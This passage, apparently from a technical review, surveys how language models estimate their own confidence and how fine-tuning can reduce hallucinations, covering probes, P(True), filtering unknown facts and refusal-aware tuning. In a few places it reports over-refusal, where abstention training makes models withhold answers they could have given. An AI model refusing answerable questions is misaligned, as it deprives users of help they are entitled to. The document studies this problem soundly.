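P(IK) may measure how hard a question is rather than whether a particular model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. The model that knew the answers was more confident in both cases, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. So some of the signal is specific to the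 model, but much of it probably reflects general difficulty. This is a weakness for honesty training, because the right label depends on which model is being trained.

But P(IK) depends on more than the question's wording. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

ASPIRE (Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to judge answers instead of questions. According to *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it first adapts the model to the task by soft prompt tuning, which learns a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, and then trains a self-evaluation score on answers sampled from the model itself, so the training covers the kinds of mistakes that model makes. Chen and colleagues developed ASPIRE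 only for models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so it is weak evidence about today's assistants.

### Confidence in words and numbers

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other prompts ask for a number. Unlike P(True), stated confidence needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities.

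The confidence levels that models report tend to be too high, and they depend on how the researcher asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Slightly different prompts produced confidence scores that barely correlated. The scores looked well calibrated mainly because they clustered around the model's overall accuracy, like those of the model above that always reports 0.6. Agreement between samples was worse calibrated but about twice as good at separating answers by how likely they were to be right.

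Larger models can have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age from their writing. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5, so its confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right (a correlation of 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong. Guessing an author's age is quite different from recalling a fact, so these correlations may not hold for factual questions.

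Stated confidence can still reduce false answers. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, list the information each question required and score their confidence in each item. A model answered only if its average score was at least 0.9. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, while the models still answered 87.6%. Withholding the same share at random would have left about 11.5% wrong, so the scores carried some information about which answers were wrong. But Şenol counts 69% of the abstentions as lost value, meaning most of them did not prevent an error. The procedure also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

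### Reading the activations with a probe

A probe doesn't ask the model anything. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, for every token. A probe takes one of these vectors, $\mathbf{x}$, and estimates the probability that the answer is right:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}.$$

This is a logistic regression. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are all it has to learn.

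Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a typical method. The model answers each training question once at a temperature of zero, and another model grades the answer against a reference. The researchers save the final layer's vector at the last token of the answer. They then fit a probe to these vectors without changing the language model. They choose the probe weights that make the observed grades most probable, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't just memorise its examples. They use 80% of the questions for fitting and the rest to choose the strength of the penalty.

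The grades are essential because a vector alone doesn't show which directions go with right answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 5,000 to 10,000 training questions with reference answers for each dataset. Ghosh and colleagues avoided the need for reference answers by training probes to predict whether the model's samples would disagree. But a probe trained this way learns to score a wrong answer well when the samples all agree on it.

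The probe's position also matters. At the last token of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe estimates something like P(IK) and gives every answer to that question the same score. At the last token of the answer, the probe can score that particular answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used both positions to choose examples for abstention training and found that neither was consistently better.

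In longer replies, the best place to read the model's activations may be the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence that names Connecticut's capital and then describes it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the end of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer. P(True) scored 0.66, or 0.74 in a version that used only the exact answer.

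To test whether probes merely pick up on wording, such as long questions or rare words, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used a classifier given only word frequencies and text lengths. It scored about 0.59 when predicting whether the model's second attempt would be right, so surface features alone explain little in that case.

A bigger problem is that probes transfer poorly between different kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat a simple score based on the model's token probabilities, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia therefore needs new labels before anyone relies on it for mathematics, much as P(IK) does.

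### Does self-evaluation add anything to sampling?

In their 2024 paper, Gekhman and colleagues compared P(True) with labels from their 170 sampled answers. With the sampled answers, they called a question unknown if none was right. With P(True), they showed the model the reference answer and called the question unknown if P(True) fell below a cutoff. They then fine-tuned the model and tested it on the questions each method had labelled unknown. If the labels were good, the model should still have failed nearly all of them. It got at most 3.2% right when the labels came from sampled answers, and many more when they came from P(True), with a cutoff that labelled a similar share of questions unknown. Training the model to abstain on the questions P(True) labelled unknown would therefore have caused more over-refusal.

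Gekhman and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and it covers only one model, PaLM 2-S. The test also somewhat favours sampling, because it checks whether the model can produce an answer, as sampling does, whereas P(True) measures whether the model can identify a correct answer it is given.

Testing whether a model recognizes right answers can reveal knowledge that sampling misses. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues scored all the candidate answers to each question and counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. In every test, P(True) did better than the probability of producing the answer. A probe beat the best of the other scores by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. Asking the models to state a score worked poorly.

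The probe was trained mostly on questions the model could already answer, so that it would learn to judge answers and not just recognize hard questions. Each right answer was paired with a wrong answer to the same question.

One of their examples shows how the signals can differ. Asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. P(True) gave 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Even with this ranking, a system that abstained below 0.5 would have withheld every answer, including the right ones, because the probe's top score was 0.47.

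Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested that decision directly on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They used each signal to withhold the same number of answers and counted how many of the withheld answers were wrong. On average, 59% were wrong with token probability, 75% with P(True) and 85% with semantic entropy over ten samples. The next table shows one of the nine combinations of model and question set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia, at a coverage of 73%. Some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

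| Signal | Withheld answers that were wrong | Risk | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 40% | none |
| Token probability | 44% | 38% | almost none |
| P(True) | 75% | 26% | one short judgement |
| Probe | 84% | 23% | one small calculation |
| Semantic entropy | 87% | 22% | ten answers, compared by meaning |

P(True) gets most of the benefit of sampling with a fraction of the compute. The probe nearly matches sampling here, and across all nine cases the two had almost the same average risk at these coverages (31.5% and 31.3%), so a probe looks like the better choice for a developer who already has graded answers. These results are for the starting models, and further training can weaken some of the signals.

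A smaller test suggests the opposite. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions each. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for one and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three more samples. Combining the two signals in fixed proportions did not reliably improve the results. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could change the result a lot, and three samples give a much coarser measure than ten. Even in this test, asking for confidence in the same answers again with an equivalent prompt changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at a cutoff of 0.8.

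The two studies may not conflict, since they used different models, prompts and numbers of samples. But given their results, we shouldn't assume that one signal is always best. It seems safer to compare the signals on a few hundred graded questions, using the model and subject at hand.

### When the model endorses its own mistake

A model that has learned something false may also confirm it when asked. When all ten answers to the Han Solo question are "Rogue One", P(True) may well be high too, because whatever led the model to give the wrong title can also lead it to judge that title correct. Unanimous errors were common even in Meyer and colleagues' small test, at six of the 17.

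A probe learns from outside grades, so it can detect some wrong answers that the model wouldn't reject, provided the activations behind wrong answers differ from those behind right ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the model's stated confidence predicted correctness at close to chance level. So the activations can contain information about errors that the model doesn't report.

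The difference is much harder to detect for consistent errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error from the activations. When the model gave many different answers, the probes recognised the pattern well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. When it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

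Some of these errors aren't settled beliefs. Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, which substantially raised accuracy on questions where Mistral-7B-Instruct usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The model had apparently stored something that favoured the right answer, even though it seldom gave it. If a model has no such information stored, a probe may still detect that the question resembles others the model gets wrong, but it can't find a correct belief.

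A probe's reading of what a model believes can change too. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the reading moved with whichever answer the model ended up keeping. If a model is talked into a false answer, the probe's reading might therefore also indicate more confidence in that answer.

A second model can help detect the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answers through another model, trained a second probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This detected self-consistent errors much better, even when the second model had only 3 billion parameters. But the combined score reflects the second model's knowledge as well as the first's.

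The objection matters most when a model's ratings of its own answers are used to train it. Preference training that rewards highly rated answers can reinforce false answers that the model already rates as true.

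## Training on answers the model can support

Developers who know roughly what a model knows can reduce fabrication without teaching it to refuse. They can remove training examples whose answers the model has no basis for giving. For long answers, they can also have the model write several drafts and train it towards the drafts with fewer doubtful claims.

The models described here answer every short question, so their coverage is 100%, except in one experiment that used "I don't know" as a training target. When a model answers every question, a lower risk means it has become better at answering.

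### Filtering out unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and sorted the questions into four categories based on those answers.

| Category | 10 answers at temperature 0 | 160 answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | 23% |
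| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, PaLM 2-S answered Belmopan with some prompts and Punta Gorda, the right answer, with others. That question is MaybeKnown. The first three categories make up the "Known" questions.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown questions ranged from none to all. The target was always the correct answer. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each set and tested it on new questions about the same 12 types of fact, such as where a place is. In some runs they stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest (early stopping), which happened after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In others they continued for 50 passes, by which point the model gave the target answer to every training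 question.

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose, most of all in the longest training runs. But a set with more Unknown questions also has fewer Known ones, which could explain the drop by itself. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown questions and trained again on what remained. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the data, the models trained on the smaller sets were clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of questions deleted. So the Unknown questions did reduce accuracy, but mostly after the model had learned their answers.

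That took a long time. When accuracy peaked, the model had learned most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The researchers counted how many of each it had learned after every pass, and fitted a linear formula for test accuracy in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts cover only the answers the model has learned. By this formula, learning the Unknown half of a training set lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

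The harm also extended to seven types of fact that were not in the training data, although the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0). A model that learns the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore become worse at naming who founded a company.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute over Schulman's argument that training a model on answers it can't support teaches it to guess. Fine-tuning eventually taught the model the new facts, as his critics expected, but it also made the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

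### Why the best-known facts are not enough

If Unknown questions do harm, a training set of only HighlyKnown questions might be the safest. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time, again with sets of equal size. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly, with early stopping in every column except the last.

| Training questions | All | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, after 50 passes |
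|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown questions beat training on HighlyKnown ones by 3 points overall and by almost 10 points on MaybeKnown test questions, with practically no loss on HighlyKnown test questions. A plausible reason is that the model already answers every HighlyKnown question correctly, so training on them gives it no practice at producing answers it knows less well.

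The bottom row shows that the natural mix, with 36% Unknown questions, did as well as the best filtered set when training stopped early. A developer with one task and a good set of validation questions may therefore gain little from filtering. Filtering should matter more when the training data covers many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point.

Training for too long can make a model much worse at answering questions it could already answer. HighlyKnown test questions are those the model answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. After 50 passes on Unknown questions alone, it answered only 55.8% of them correctly, down from 95.6% at early stopping. All these figures come from one model, and its answers were only a few words long.

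### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Filtering doesn't help developers who want the model to learn the new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to teach new facts without damaging what the model already knows. They sorted questions into the same four categories and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. Their main test used other HighlyKnown questions.

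In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its test accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown questions, accuracy stayed close to 96%.

Their solution was self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on the HighlyKnown questions and kept a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the questions with the loss

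$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The first term pushes the model towards the target answers. The second grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$, set to 1 in these experiments, controls its weight. With this loss, accuracy on the test questions fell by only about 2 points from its peak. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, ending less than 1.5 points behind.

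Other groups of questions responded differently. The table gives approximate accuracy for each group, on questions that were not in the training data.

| Group | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | HighlyKnown facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 93% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| MaybeKnown | 64% | 43% | 58% | 60% |
| WeaklyKnown | 15–17% | 14% | 13% | 4–5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning hurt recall of MaybeKnown facts the most, lowering it by 21 points. A test that covers only secure knowledge would miss this loss. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone protected the first two groups best but eliminated most of the model's already poor recall of WeaklyKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this training reinforces a way of retrieving facts that works only for well-stored ones. That explanation would also fit the 2024 results.

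This side effect matters more when a larger share of the questions are about WeaklyKnown facts. These facts made up about 5% of the questions here, so the loss lowers overall accuracy by roughly 0.6 points. In the 2024 dataset, where they made up 17%, the same loss on them would lower overall accuracy by about 2 points.

The main results held for two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning left their accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions 11 to 12 points below that of models trained only on known facts, compared with 2 to 3 points below for self-distillation.

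Half the examples in these training sets were Unknown by design, so the researchers also tried 15,000 examples from the instruction data used to train Stanford's Alpaca. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the model knew from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. The self-distilled model was also slightly better at following instructions. The net loss of 2.5 points from ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller than the 15-point loss in the controlled experiment, probably because few of the Alpaca examples depend on a fact the model doesn't know.

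### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues then asked why the old answers disappear. They taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million invented facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on facts with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

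Their explanation treats the model as a memory that stores a vector $k$ for each subject, called its key, and links it to a vector $u$ for the answer. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$. For an old subject $h$, the score of any candidate answer $y$ then changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is zero, the old fact is unaffected. The keys for "Bergadena" and "Milan" overlap a lot, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece.

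To test this further, they replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random characters. With 10,000 invented facts, the loss was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 with one part replaced, 3.8 with two parts replaced, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The four groups ranked in the same order on the overlap they had measured before training.

Kaplan and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that unknown facts simply teach a habit of answering without knowledge, since random identifiers should teach that habit too. This argument is persuasive about the loss of known facts, but the test included only questions the model could answer beforehand. A model might keep every known fact and still learn to invent answers to questions it can't answer, which is closer to what Schulman described.

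### Guesses follow the unfamiliar training examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied exactly those questions. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. The best it can do is a blind guess that ignores the question:

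$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the target for unfamiliar example $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution of answers used for all unfamiliar examples. If this is right, the model should default to the same guess when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first copy's training data, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the answer, while the familiar ones still used all four letters. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's choices moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

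The same thing happened with open trivia questions. A model trained on the correct answers to unfamiliar questions gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the training answer to unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model gave that response instead.

This is good evidence for Schulman's claim, because Kang and colleagues changed only the targets of the unfamiliar examples. It also shows a weakness of filtering, which removes examples that teach the model to answer unfamiliar questions with a confident name or date, but doesn't teach it a better response. If every remaining example ends in a confident answer, the model will presumably keep giving them.

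### When more accurate text makes a model less accurate

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, only some of which the model knows. Deleting the whole example would remove those claims too. One alternative is to train on text the model wrote itself, which is less likely to contain facts the model has never learned.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared this with training on better text from elsewhere. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, both unaided and with retrieval, where a search system first supplies relevant passages. They graded the results with FActScore, a program that splits a text into single claims and checks each one against an outside source. The biographies written with retrieval averaged 18.6 correct and 15.9 incorrect claims, compared with 14.4 and 22.0 for those written unaided.

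They used these texts in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a text. In preference training, it sees two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. They used a common form called direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. The model being trained gives a response the probability $\pi$, and a frozen copy from before the training gives it $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely than it was at the start and the other becomes less likely.

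The table shows the average number of claims when the trained models wrote biographies of 183 other people without retrieval.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with retrieval | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preferring its own more accurate drafts | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preferring biographies written with retrieval to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 |

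Training the model to prefer the more accurate biographies added 13 false claims per biography. Those texts differed from the model's own drafts mainly by including details it didn't know. The model seems to have learned to supply such details, and without the search system it had to make them up.

Lin and colleagues then applied this to a general assistant based on Llama 2 70B. They used a model to identify which prompts call for facts. For those, they replaced the human-written training answers with the model's own and added preference pairs made from its more and less accurate drafts. For other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, they kept the human answers. The resulting assistant scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than one trained with the standard procedure and followed instructions about as well.

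### Scoring drafts by what the model believes

Lin and colleagues ranked the drafts by checking them against retrieved text. A year earlier, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had tried to rank them using only a model's own confidence. Their method, known as FactTune, works in five steps:

1. Sample several drafts for each prompt at a temperature of 1. They used ten for each biography and six for each medical question.
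2. Have GPT-3.5 split each draft into single claims and turn each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. Sample 20 answers to each question and group the matching ones. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.
4. Average the scores of all the claims in a draft.
5. Pair up the drafts for each prompt, mark the one with the higher average as preferred, and train with DPO.

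Ten drafts for a prompt give up to 45 pairs, so a few hundred prompts are enough for thousands of comparisons. After training, the model writes a single answer, with no extra sampling.

The third step is flawed because the largest group of answers may not agree with the claim in the draft. Suppose a draft gives someone's birth year as 1951, but 18 of the 20 new answers give 1955. The claim still gets a score of 0.9, because the score measures how consistently the model answers the question. Counting only the answers that match the claim would give a score of at most 0.1.

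Tian and colleagues also tested a version that scored the claims by checking them against Wikipedia instead. For biographies by Llama 2 7B, this raised the average number of correct claims from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut incorrect ones from 5.2 to 2.0.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) ranked drafts by the model's own judgment of their truth instead of by agreement. They computed P(True), the probability the model assigns to a claim being true, for each claim and averaged it over the draft. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers first trained them to judge answers, using about 82,000 prompts. They labelled the model's own sampled answers as true or false by comparing them with reference answers. The method therefore needs references to train the model as a judge, though not for the biographies themselves.

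### Counting correct and incorrect claims separately

Precision is the share of claims that are correct, and it equals one minus the risk if each claim counts as an answer. A model can raise its precision by adding correct claims or by dropping doubtful ones, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. The next table therefore gives the average number of claims per answer before and after preference training. The drafts in each row were ranked by a model's confidence, without checking them against outside text.

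| Scoring method, task and model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, biographies, Llama 1 7B | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 | 57% → 78% |
| Agreement, biographies, Llama 2 7B | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 70% → 85% |
| Agreement, medical, Llama 1 7B | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 | 63% → 64% |
| Agreement, medical, Llama 2 7B | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 | 64% → 70% |
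| Trained P(True), biographies, Llama 1 7B | 7.7 → 8.5 | 16.9 → 13.5 | 31% → 38% |
| Trained P(True), biographies, Llama 2 7B | 8.8 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 14.4 | 41% → 47% |

Precision rises in every row, but for different reasons. In the top row, the biographies had about nine fewer incorrect claims and three fewer correct ones after training. Dropping the same number of claims at random would have removed about six of each, so the training made the model more selective as well as briefer.

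In the bottom row, precision improved, but each biography gained 1.8 incorrect claims along with 3.3 correct ones. If a correct claim adds one point and an incorrect one subtracts $c$, the score improves only when $c$ is below about 1.8. A reader who wants as few false claims as possible would be better off with the original model.

The rows come from different studies with different prompts, so their counts aren't directly comparable. Tian and colleagues found that the agreement method reduced incorrect claims, but when Zhang, Peng and colleagues reproduced it on Llama 2 7B, incorrect claims rose from 12.7 to 16.2. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to their using far fewer training prompts. The effect on length therefore seems to depend on the details of the training as well as on the score.

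Tian and colleagues took both the drafts and the confidence scores from Llama 1, even when they trained Llama 2, which is another reason to be cautious about the agreement rows for Llama 2. The results show that an older model's confidence can help train a newer one, but they aren't a clean test of using a model's own knowledge.

Training on rankings of whole drafts can also reinforce false sentences in the preferred draft and penalize true ones in the rejected draft. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as true or false so that training can avoid both errors.

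### Reward models can be fooled by unfamiliar claims

Kang and colleagues worked on long answers too, using reinforcement learning. Checking every claim during training would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts an answer's score. The true score was two points for each correct claim and minus three for each incorrect one. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being right changes the expected score by $2p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.6. A model trained on this score should leave out claims it is less than 60% sure of.

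But the reward model's knowledge is also limited. Training it on graded answers from GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, taught it to score unfamiliar claims highly, because many claims it couldn't verify had received high scores. Training it on graded answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from, taught it to give unfamiliar claims low scores, because most of them were wrong.

With the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, 53% of the final model's claims in biographies and 54% in plot summaries were true. With the other reward model, 64% and 80% were true. Both versions made about the same number of true claims, so the improvement came from making fewer false ones. The more accurate version also made at least as many true claims as the model did before reinforcement learning.

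The change is visible in the summaries. For the film *The Whales of August*, the original model named a fictional town as the setting and described the characters in detail. The retrained model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

### Marking which steps are reliable

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide explicitly what to leave out of an answer. Its method, calibration-aware generation, is for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The model still explores freely in these steps, but it learns to mark each one as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable ones.

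To make the training data, the researchers collected the model's reasoning and answers for 5,000 questions. A program split each reasoning step into claims and searched the web for support for each one. If the share of a step's claims that had support reached a cutoff, the researchers labelled the step reliable. GPT-5 then rewrote each final answer to remove or soften anything based on unreliable steps, and was told to add nothing new. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The researchers then trained the model to produce the steps, the labels and the rewritten answer.

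These labels come from web searches, not from the model's samples or judgement. The method is included here because the trained model has to predict the labels without searching, much as P(IK) predicts graded results from the question alone.

As with short answers, the right cutoff depends on how serious a mistake would be. Luo and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.6 and found that 0.4 to 0.5 worked best on a measure that combines precision with the amount of correct information. Lower cutoffs let more false claims through, and higher ones removed too much useful information.

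The next table shows averages over five sets of prompts. Recall, the measure of correct information, is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The two smallest models also trained on feedback from the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 65% | 75% | 73% |
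| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 70% | 68% | 79% |

The labels and the rewritten answers worked much better together than separately. For Qwen3-14B, the combined score was 67.5 before training. Training on the original answers with labels raised it to 68.0, training on rewritten answers without labels raised it to 69.7, and training on rewritten answers with labels raised it to 73.1. The model also uses the labels when it writes. Changing unreliable labels to reliable ones partway through made the final answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

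Refusing entire questions was a poor alternative for answers of this length. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain scored 30.2 on the combined measure, compared with 65.6 for the original model, because each refusal also discarded the correct claims the answer would have contained.

### How much detail disappears

The recall figures suggest that calibration-aware generation removes false claims while losing few correct ones, but they probably understate the loss. The three Qwen3 models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the missing text was false and some was padding, but recall can miss the loss of correct claims because it stops at 100% once an answer reaches the expected number, which Luo and colleagues set at the median across the models' responses. If that number is 20, cutting an answer from 45 correct claims to 20 doesn't change its recall. Reporting the average number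 of correct claims, as the earlier studies did, would show how much useful detail was removed along with the errors.

A short-answer test has a fixed list of questions, so anyone can count how many a model left unanswered. There is no such list for a biography, so if the model omits a date of birth without saying "I don't know", the reader can't tell whether the date was unknown or unimportant.

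## Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

Kang and colleagues taught a model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions by using that response as the training answer for them. In refusal-aware tuning, developers apply this idea systematically. They find the questions the starting model gets wrong, mark them as uncertain or make "I don't know" the target answer, and fine-tune the model on the result. Getting a model to abstain this way is fairly easy, but it is much harder to stop it from abstaining on questions it could have answered.

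### R-Tuning and its two kinds of target

In R-Tuning, a 2023 method that sorts questions by grading one answer to each, Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of target for the questions the model got wrong. Suppose the model is asked where Blaine Willenborg was born and answers New York. The main version keeps the right answer, Miami, in the target, then adds the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and the reply "I am unsure". For questions the model got right, the reply is "I am sure". The other version replaces "Miami" with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known", and doesn't change the targets for questions the model got right.

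Keeping the answer uses every reference answer and teaches the model to give both an answer and a verdict on it. But it also trains the model to produce "Miami" without any basis, which Schulman warned against, although here the model also learns to express doubt. Replacing the answer avoids that problem, but the model then either answers or abstains, and gives no verdict that could be used to rank its answers.

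Both versions use the ordinary fine-tuning loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where the sum covers only the $T$ tokens of the answer and the statement of certainty. The model reads the question but doesn't learn to predict it.

At test time, the main version first answers. The researchers then append the "Are you sure" question and the words "I am", and read the model's probabilities for "sure" and "unsure". They combine these with the probability of the answer to get a confidence score. This method is close to P(True), except that the model has been trained to make the judgement.

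To compare models, they ranked the test answers from most to least confident and computed the average precision (AP):

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

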